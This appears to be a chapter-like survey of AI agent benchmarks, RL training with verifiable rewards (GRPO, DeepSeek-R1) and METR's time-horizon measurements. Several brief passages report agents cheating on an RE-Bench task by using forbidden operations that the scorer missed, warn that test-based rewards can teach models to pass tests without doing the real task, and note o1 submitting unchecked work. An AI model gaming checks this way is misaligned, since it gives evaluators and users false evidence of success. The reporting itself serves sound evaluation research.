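The questions in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) are simple for people but take patience. One involves finding an astronaut in a NASA photograph, working out which member of his astronaut group had spent the least time in space, and giving that time in minutes. People needed about 6 minutes for the simplest questions and 17 for the hardest. GPT-4 answered at most 30% of the easiest questions and none of the hardest, even though a person had chosen suitable plugins for it. AutoGPT, which chose its own tools, did worse. It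 scored 15% on questions that take up to about five steps, below 1% on those that take five to ten, and zero on the longest, according to scores reproduced in *Eliza* (2025).

Scores on all three tests have since risen considerably. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded a score of 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 on GAIA's public questions. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that its computer-using agent scored 58.1% on WebArena. Researchers now often use WebArena-Lite, a checked set of 165 tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025) explains that many of the original tasks can't be completed and cites the human score of 78% as support. That score is weak evidence of this, because Zhou and colleagues traced half of the human failures to misread requests and incomplete work.

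SWE-bench also had flaws. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists vague issue descriptions and tests so specific that they could reject a valid solution. OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench released a corrected set, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024, and by November 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had solved about 81% of its tasks. All these scores come from models older than the best ones of late 2026, so they are better read as lower bounds on what agents can do now. Newer tests combine skills that the 2023 tests measured separately. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), for example, an agent both writes software and operates a computer in one task.

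### The same model with a different interface

Early SWE-bench scores depended heavily on what the model could do with the code. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) kept the model the same and changed the software around it. On a set of 300 SWE-bench problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% when a search program chose the files and the model wrote its change in one go. It solved 11.00% as an agent with an ordinary Linux command line, and 18.00% with an interface the researchers designed for language models.

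Programmers can skim a long printout and ignore most of it. A model has to process every token, and irrelevant text can make its predictions worse. The designed interface therefore shows 100 numbered lines of a file at a time. One command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A syntax checker rejects edits that would break the file and explains why. Searches return at most 50 matches, and the interface shortens all but the five most recent results to a single line each. The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

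| Interface | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full design | 18.0 |
| 30 lines of a file at a time | 14.3 |
| Whole file at once | 12.7 |
| No syntax checker | 15.0 |
| No special editing command | 10.3 |
| No special search commands | 15.7 |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0 |
| Full history kept | 15.0 |

On 300 problems, a difference of three percentage points is only nine problems, so the smaller effects are uncertain. Without the editing command, the agent solved 23 fewer problems, which is harder to attribute to chance. Showing search results one by one, as many text editors do for people, was worse than having no search commands. The agent tended to step through every match until it ran out of money or context.

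The syntax checker helped because mistakes tended to lead to more mistakes. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. The interface had been tuned for GPT-4 Turbo, yet it also helped Claude 3 Opus, which solved 10.5% of the full SWE-bench with it and 3.8% without taking any actions. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) goes further and argues that developers should redesign software itself for agents, so that agents no longer need a special layer on top of programs made for people.

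Even with a better interface, the agent failed to solve 82% of the 300 problems. More time would probably not have helped much, because successful runs typically took 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. Yang and colleagues used another model to sort the failures by cause. Repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of them, which better tools might reduce. In 52.0%, the agent had produced a fix that was wrong or too narrow, and reducing those failures required a more capable model.

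## Training on tasks with checkable results, 2024 to 2026

Codex solved far more programming problems with 100 attempts than with one, so it could solve many problems that it seldom solved on the first attempt. From 2024, developers used automatic checks on a large scale to train models to succeed more often on the first attempt. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It produced "reasoning models", which write at length before they answer, and later helped produce more capable agents.

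### One cycle of training

Each training cycle starts with a task whose result software can check. The model makes several attempts, which differ because it draws its tokens at random. A program then checks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer, and a wrong answer scores zero even if it is fluent. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable, and the next cycle uses the adjusted model. InstructGPT's training was similar, but its scores came from a reward model trained on human preferences.

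The Chinese company DeepSeek published its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same question. For a question q, the model writes a group of attempts o₁ … o_G, and the checks give them rewards r₁ … r_G. The advantage of an attempt is the distance of its reward from the group's average, in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

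Suppose the question is how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24, and one of four attempts gets it right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 18 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0 | −0.58 |

If three of the four had been right, each correct attempt would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a correct attempt counts for more on a hard question than on an easy one. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

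The algorithm then looks for parameters that increase the average of this quantity over the group:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D(π_new ‖ π_ref)

where ρᵢ = π_new(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

Here π_old is the model that wrote the attempts and π_new is the adjusted model, so ρᵢ measures how much more or less probable an attempt has become. Increasing ρ for the correct attempt or reducing it for the wrong ones raises the total. The clip function limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. With ε = 0.2, for example, making the correct attempt more than 1.2 times as probable as before raises the total no further. The last term, weighted by β, penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, much as in InstructGPT's training. PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, needs a second network, usually of similar size, to estimate how much reward to expect.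 GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports o1's results on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. With one attempt per problem on the 2024 exam, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised o1's score to 83%.

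o1's accuracy rose smoothly with the computation used in training and with the computation used to think before answering, but each further gain required multiplying the computation. Writing out more steps helps for the same reasons as in chain-of-thought prompting. In that method, though, the model copied the style of reasoning in its examples, while reinforcement learning favours whatever reasoning leads to correct answers. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working. The agents of 2023 had often failed because they didn't do these things.

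OpenAI did not publish its algorithm, so DeepSeek's January 2025 paper gave outside researchers a much clearer view of how such training could work. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and trained it on mathematics, programming and logic problems without first training it on worked solutions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

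The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. Accounts from early 2025, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give the single-attempt score as 71.0%; the 77.9% figure comes from the revised paper. R1-Zero's responses also grew longer during training, although it was not rewarded for length. It began checking its work and trying alternatives, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

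R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, further fine-tuning and a second stage of reinforcement learning that also covered general requests. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, but it was much better at following instructions.

R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the corrected set of real software repairs, compared with 43.2% for R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because software tests take a long time to run. R1 also couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version, because it considered training environments for tool use fairly easy to build.

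### From single answers to whole runs

To train an agent this way, developers treat a complete run as one attempt. For the leap-year repair described earlier, software would start a fresh copy of the billing program in a sealed-off environment and give the model its tools. The model would read files, edit code and run tests until it stopped or used up its budget. The software would then run a final set of tests and record a 1 or a 0. Starting from sixteen identical copies of the program would give sixteen runs to compare. For tasks on a computer desktop, the software restores a saved state of the machine before each run and inspects the files and settings afterwards.

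In 2021, WebGPT's developers rewarded whole browsing sessions using a learned model of human preferences. Code can be checked more directly. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that software can save and replay the state of a repository, and that tests can define success. The paper is about evaluation, but training needs both of these too.

This training depends on good tests. Peng and colleagues cite an audit that compared automatic verdicts on agents' runs with those of a separate judge. The two disagreed on 1.4% of runs when the checks were written by hand for the task, and on 32.4% when the checks were tests taken from programmers' original code changes. Using tests of the second kind as the reward will strengthen some faulty work and discourage some sound work. It may also teach a model to pass the tests rather than do what the user wants. Models are harder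 to train this way on work that no automatic check can judge, such as most writing.

### Assigning credit for a distant result

A run of 60 actions produces one reward, and GRPO gives every action in the run the same advantage. Suppose two runs both find and correct the faulty function, but the first succeeds while the second then deletes a file the program needs and fails. The update makes the correct repair more probable because of the first run and less probable because of the second.

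Over many runs, this noise partly averages out. If reading the failing test first leads to success more often than skipping it does, it will appear more often in runs with positive advantages. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes work arguing that GRPO's group comparison indirectly produces a form of step-by-step credit. Longer runs make this harder because they contain more actions and take longer to collect. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes agents that settled into repetitive, safe behaviour when their only feedback came at the end of a run.

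Successful runs also become rarer as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes 19% of 16-step tasks and about 0.1% of 64-step tasks. If it makes 16 attempts at each task, at least one succeeds in 96% of groups for the 16-step tasks, but in only about 2% of groups for the 64-step tasks. In the remaining groups every attempt fails, so GRPO has no differences in reward to train on.

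Experiments with small models show both problems. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, the text game set in a simulated house. The model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that need at most four actions and 53.5% of those that need more than seven. Between 39% and 47% of training runs made partial progress but received the same reward of zero as complete failures. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training when rewards were given only for the final outcome, compared with about 95% under the paper's method.

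One remedy is to reward intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier mathematics experiment in which a reward model that scored every step of a solution clearly outperformed one that scored only the answer. But training the step-level model required 800,000 human labels, and collecting that many for each kind of agent task would be impractical. Researchers have therefore looked for step-level rewards that need no human labels, or for ways to shorten the path to the final reward.

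### Training at longer horizons

Longer tasks usually contain harder decisions as well as more of them, which makes it difficult to tell how length alone affects training. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks with the same rules and the same reasoning that differed only in how many actions success required. Increasing the number of actions was enough to make training severely unstable. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of finding successful runs and of identifying which actions in them contributed to success.

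*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that training on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation became more stable when the agent could use actions that bundled several steps, and when the researchers divided the goal into subgoals. Agents trained with these shorter horizons could often solve longer versions of the tasks without further training.

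Perfect performance on short tasks doesn't guarantee success on longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on correct examples of four-stage tasks until it completed all of them. It then completed 25% of eight-stage tasks and no sixteen-stage tasks. Compounding mistakes were only part of the reason. Even when given a correct history up to each decision, the model chose the right action after the fourth stage only 68.8% of the time in eight-stage tasks and 50.4% in sixteen-stage tasks. The model learned by imitation rather than reinforcement, so the result doesn't directly contradict Kim and colleagues.

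Other developers lengthen the runs as the model improves. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent for very long tasks that was trained by reinforcement learning in stages, each with a longer time limit. *Long-MDR* (2026) raises a research agent's limit on tool interactions in stages, up to 75 turns. When the untrained agent was given the full limit from the start, it tended to lose the right line of research early and fill the rest of the run with poor actions, which used computation and taught it little. Theory also supports starting with short tasks. *h1* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model of multi-step tasks, the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with the task's length if the model trains directly on the full task, and that training on shorter tasks first avoids that growth.

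Training on longer runs can also teach an agent to keep working when it should stop. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on command-line runs of different lengths. The agent trained on the longest runs was the best at recovering when a task went wrong. On a text-editing task, though, it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts and took about 23 rounds per attempt, while an agent trained on runs half as long succeeded in 5 of 8 and took 13. Eight attempts are too few to put much weight on the difference in success, but the first agent's failed runs on another task show the problem more clearly. It often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting fault, and then broke the script or kept correcting it to no effect.

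### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training lets a model solve new kinds of problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

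The trained models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During another training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell.

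A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the rate for A to 90% and lowers the rate for B to zero, so the average single-attempt score rises from 3.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only A.

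Lucky guesses don't explain much of the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning for 25 very hard problems that it had answered correctly at least once, and for 24 of them the model had produced at least one sound solution. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. The original model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. Distillation means training a model on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model, by contrast, stayed ahead of the original however many attempts both were allowed.

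The replies mostly concern how much of this limit comes from how developers train models. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are all zero, so ordinary training gets no signal from the problems beyond the model's reach. In each of three rounds, they located those problems by sampling 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

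That second figure supports Yue and colleagues. The method also partly supports them, because the new solutions came from a teacher. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build on a small amount of outside help, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities without that help. *h1* is a better test of this. It trained models on short problems joined into longer chains, rewarded only the final answer, and still found gains when models had many attempts. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve.

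Yue and colleagues have the better evidence about ordinary training of fairly small models on single answers. That evidence doesn't show that training adds no new abilities, particularly for agents. In the earlier calculation, a model with 90% reliability per step finished about one 64-step task in 850. Raising its reliability to 99% per step would let it finish more than half. The model could already do each step, but it would now complete tasks that it almost never finished before. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on repeated interaction with an environment would give a different result.

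Both sides agree that many of the abilities reinforcement learning strengthens come from pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that its base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have acquired some knowledge from those models indirectly. A model that learns more in pretraining should solve harder tasks at least occasionally, which would give reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce.

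## Measuring tasks by human working time, March 2025

Scores of 49% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on GAIA are not directly comparable, because the two tests have no common unit. Each test also covers a fairly narrow range of difficulty, so it is far too hard for some generations of models and too easy for others. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed human working time as a common unit. They timed skilled people on a wide range of tasks and gave the same tasks to models released between 2019 and 2025. They then calculated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete with a 50% success rate.

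The idea had predecessors, such as Richard Ngo's 2023 suggestion to describe AI systems by the time horizon over which they outperform most human experts. METR, where most of the paper's authors worked, also had a practical reason to try it. The agents of early 2025 seemed to have the skills for most single steps but to struggle with long sequences, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a short announcement with the same title as the paper.

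### The 170 tasks

The tasks came from three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to about 30 hours each. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. One problem is to restore as much performance as possible to a language model after the numbers it uses to represent tokens have been scrambled.

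Even the shortest HCAST tasks are too long for GPT-2 or GPT-3. To measure these models, the researchers wrote a third set of tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). It has 66 tasks that each take a person between one and 30 seconds. Some are multiple-choice questions about small decisions, such as which team should look into an alert. Others involve filling in a missing word of code or doing a simple sum. The researchers wrote all the tasks before seeing how any model did on them.

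| Human time | Set | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | SWAA | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | HCAST | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | HCAST | Find and fix a mistake in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | HCAST | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | HCAST | Make a program that tests trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

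Kwa and colleagues judged that tasks of about ten minutes are comparable to the easiest meaningful steps of a real software project. A task of about an hour can be a small project worth something by itself.

A program scores every task, and the tasks require only editing text and running commands. The instructions and supplied files contain nearly everything a competent outsider needs. At least one person had completed each task, so the researchers knew that all of them were possible. METR keeps most of the tasks private to reduce the risk that developers train models on them.

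The suite has few tasks that take people between about 15 seconds and four minutes. GPT-3.5 got 95% of the SWAA tasks right and 1% of the HCAST tasks, so its horizon lay somewhere in this gap, but there were too few tasks there to locate it exactly.

### How METR timed people

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for working faster than other testers. METR recorded their screens and audio, and threw out attempts that broke the rules, such as by using a forbidden AI tool. Of roughly 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, 286 were successful and valid.

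METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web application built for precise timing, because the usual set-up adds several seconds or more to each measurement. That extra time wouldn't matter for an hour-long task, but it would be longer than a two-second task itself.

When several people completed a task, the researchers combined their times with the geometric mean:

t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. People's times on the same task tend to differ by multiples, with a few very slow attempts, and the geometric mean gives those slow attempts less influence. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted models' success better. METR estimates that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher.

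Twenty-one of the HCAST tasks had no usable human time, so the researchers estimated their length from less formal test runs and from similar tasks. For RE-Bench, they fixed the length at eight hours and measured how well people did in that time. These people could use AI tools, which may have raised the standard that models had to meet.

Using only successful attempts probably makes some tasks look shorter than they are. On many of the longest tasks, more than half of the attempts failed, and the people who succeeded may have been unusually quick or lucky. Counting the failures would have caused a different problem, because many had little to do with the task's difficulty. Some testers lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme gave others a reason to quit early and start a more profitable task. When the researchers applied their horizon calculation to the testers, the result was about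 an hour and a half, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They considered this figure too low for the same reasons and advised against comparing it directly with the models' horizons.

The times also include work that a person doing a familiar job would skip. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

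### How the agents worked and how METR scored them

Each model attempted each task about eight times. On the longer tasks, most models used the same simple scaffold, which let them run Python code and commands and kept the history within the context window. OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview had trouble using tools and responding to their results, so METR gave them a modified scaffold. GPT-2's context window was too small for any of the scaffolds. METR gave it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, which is reasonable because the far more capable GPT-3 also failed all of them.

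The team spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adapting the software to o1, about as much on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much less on the other models. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do.

Every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. On tasks with graded scores, an agent succeeds if it reaches a threshold based on human performance. On RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so an agent that achieves most of that score still fails. Giving partial credit would have raised the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, from about one hour to nearly two. The researchers preferred the stricter rule because an average score of one half is easier to reach than human-level performance in half of the attempts.

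Agents can also pass a task by cheating. One RE-Bench problem asks for a model that predicts text without using certain operations, including division. Some agents used the forbidden operations indirectly and the scoring program missed it, though Kwa and colleagues found that this had no meaningful effect on their results. METR now uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs. Staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before settling the scores. These decisions have become more important. METR (2026) reported in June that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs.

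### From successes and failures to a time horizon

The time a task took people was a good predictor of whether models succeeded at it. When Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the models, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks. This is a correlation of 0.91, while the average correlation between two models' results was 0.73. The comparison is slightly unfair because averaging removes noise that remains in any one model's results. The pattern was also clear in the best models of the time, which completed almost every task that took people less than four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours.

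To turn one model's results into a horizon, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time t:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Written as a probability, the same curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β log₂ t))

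With t in minutes, α is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, because log₂(1) = 0. Each time the task doubles in length, the log-odds fall by β. The larger β is, the faster the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

At a 50% chance of success the odds are even, so the log-odds are zero and α = β log₂(t). Solving for t gives the 50% horizon:

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

For any other success rate p, the horizon is:

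t_p = 2^((α − ln(p / (1 − p))) / β)

METR's form of the curve gives the same predictions but has the 50% horizon as one of its two parameters. It also uses natural logarithms, which makes its β about 1.44 times as large.

Fitting the curve means finding the values of α and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable. As METR (2026) sets out in a March note on its statistical choices, this amounts to maximising the following sum over the tasks:

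Σ w [S log P + (1 − S) log(1 − P)]

Here P is the success rate the curve predicts for a task, and S is the share of attempts that succeeded. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family. For example, building a three-by-three crossword and building a five-by-five one belong to the same family, and a model that can do one can probably do the other. Each task in a family of four gets half the weight of a task that is alone in its family, which limits a large family's influence on the result.

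The method resembles one that psychologists use to score tests, in which a curve relates a person's ability and a question's difficulty to the chance of a correct answer. Psychologists estimate a question's difficulty from how often people get it right. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance from how long humans take to do it, so the result is a length of time, which is easy to interpret.

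METR also reports a range of uncertainty for each horizon. It draws random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from the original data, fits the curve again, and repeats this thousands of times. The range covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons and shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the suite. These ranges are wide for recent models.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

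OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, five months after the paper. METR's original estimates were 137 minutes for its 50% horizon and 25 minutes for its 80% horizon, figures that tdko posted on the forum LessWrong. Because the curve has only two parameters, these two numbers determine all of it:

α − β log₂(137) = 0

α − β log₂(25) = ln(4) ≈ 1.386

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives β × log₂(137/25) = 1.386. Since log₂(137/25) is about 2.454, β is about 0.565 and α is about 4.01. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.565, or about 0.57.

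An eight-hour task lasts 480 minutes, and log₂(480) is about 8.91. The log-odds of success are then 4.01 − 0.565 × 8.91, or about −1.02, which means a 26% chance. The same calculation gives the rest of this table.

| Human time | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

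The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5 should fail about a third of one-hour tasks, which are less than half as long as its 50% horizon, but should complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Two models with the same 50% horizon can have different success rates on shorter and longer tasks. If another model had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes but a β of 1, its 80% horizon would be about 52 minutes, twice as long as GPT-5's, but it would complete only 14% of eight-hour tasks.

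The horizon estimates are imprecise. According to the same LessWrong discussion, METR's 95% range for GPT-5 ran from 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and from 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the 50% estimate to 214 minutes, using a larger set of tasks.

### The trend from 2019 to early 2025

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released six years later, had a horizon of about 50 minutes in the paper's abstract and 59 minutes in its detailed results. The table gives the horizons of some of the models in between and their success rates on each set of tasks.

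| Model | Release | 50% horizon | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | About 2 seconds | 40 | – | – |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes | 97 | 30 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 98 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes | 100 | 38 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 29 minutes | 99 | 46 | 11 |
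| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 100 | 54 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 100 | 58 | 4 |

From GPT-4 onward, nearly all of the measured difference between models comes from the HCAST tasks, because the SWAA tasks had become too easy and the RE-Bench problems were still too hard.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models of each period had doubled every 212 days, or about every seven months, with a 95% range of 171 to 249 days. Comparing the two ends of the table gives roughly the same rate. Going from 2 seconds to 59 minutes in six years takes almost 11 doublings, or one every six to seven months.

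The trend is more certain than the horizon of any one model. Some tasks are unusually easy or hard for all the models, so a different selection of tasks would tend to raise or lower all the horizons together. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would be the same.

The order of data collection provided a further test. The researchers first measured only models from 2023 and 2024, using HCAST and RE-Bench, and found a doubling time of about six months with very wide uncertainty. They then created the SWAA tasks to measure older models. The trend since 2023 extended backward fairly well to GPT-2, which made it less likely that the first result came from a few unusual models. The doubling time since 2023 was 191 days without the SWAA tasks, compared with 212 days for the full period.

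The horizon may have grown faster near the end of the period. It doubled about eight times in the 57 months between GPT-2 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4, or once every seven months, and then nearly three times in the next 15 months. Kwa and colleagues noticed this acceleration but had too few models to tell whether it was real.

The paper also compares three shapes for the growth curve. Linear growth adds the same number of minutes to the horizon every year. Exponential growth multiplies the horizon by the same factor every year, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before it, and the horizon becomes infinite at a particular date.

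The exponential curve accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and the other two fitted poorly. A straight line doesn't work because, as the table shows, the horizon grew by less than nine minutes in the first 57 months and by 50 minutes in the next 15. The hyperbolic curve's poor fit is evidence against one form of accelerating growth, but milder forms could still fit. A curve with more parameters could bend slightly upward, for example, but the researchers thought it would mostly fit noise because there were only about a dozen leading models. They also couldn't rule out that growth would eventually level off, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential.

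The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days, but it was much shorter, at about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

To see what had improved, Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in 2. This fits OpenAI's account that o1 learned during training to try a different approach when one wasn't working. But o1 gave up early or submitted unchecked work in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks because it had completed more of the easy ones.

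The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The added word "Software" clarifies the scope of the tasks. This version also reports a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

### Common misreadings

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent runs. The two are easy to confuse when a developer announces that a model has worked for many hours. METR measured a horizon of 1 hour 53 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had described as working continuously for 30 hours. In the LessWrong discussion of METR's results, one reader asked what the 30 hours could mean if the model couldn't reliably do two hours of human work, and noted that anyone could make a model run that long by slowing it down. Both figures can be correct, because a long run may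 contain many shorter tasks or a lot of repetition.

o1 and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet had horizons of 39 and 29 minutes, but both completed some tasks that take people more than four hours and failed some that were much shorter than their horizons. The horizon is easy to mistake for a limit on the length of task a model can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* at one point describes a model's result as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", although it later explains the 50% calculation correctly.

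A model with a 50% success rate on tasks near its horizon can still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each task, eight attempts would all end the same way on fewer than one task in a hundred.

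Running an agent again may help with a task from the mixed third, but is unlikely to help with one it always fails. Length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. Kwa and colleagues found that even after allowing for length, models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40.

METR's human times come from people new to the project. To test how much this matters, METR asked outside contractors to fix problems in its own software that its staff had already fixed. One fix took a member of staff 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On the four problems timed for both groups, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff, and one of their fixes wasn't good enough to use. By those ratios, two hours of a contractor's work would take someone who knows the code 7 to 24 minutes. Four problems are too few to establish a general rate,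 but the agents' results on METR's problems were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the staff's times would predict.

An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace someone who works an eight-hour day, because most of that person's work depends on knowledge of the project and of the people involved. METR's tasks are also well specified and can be scored by a program, and few jobs consist of such tasks. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different.

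Even where the tasks are similar, a 50% success rate may be too low to be useful. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because a failure has serious consequences or is hard to detect. On GPT-5's fitted curve, a 98% success rate corresponds to tasks of about one minute. This estimate is very rough, since METR's data can't support horizon estimates at such high success rates. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faulty scoring in far fewer than 1% of them.

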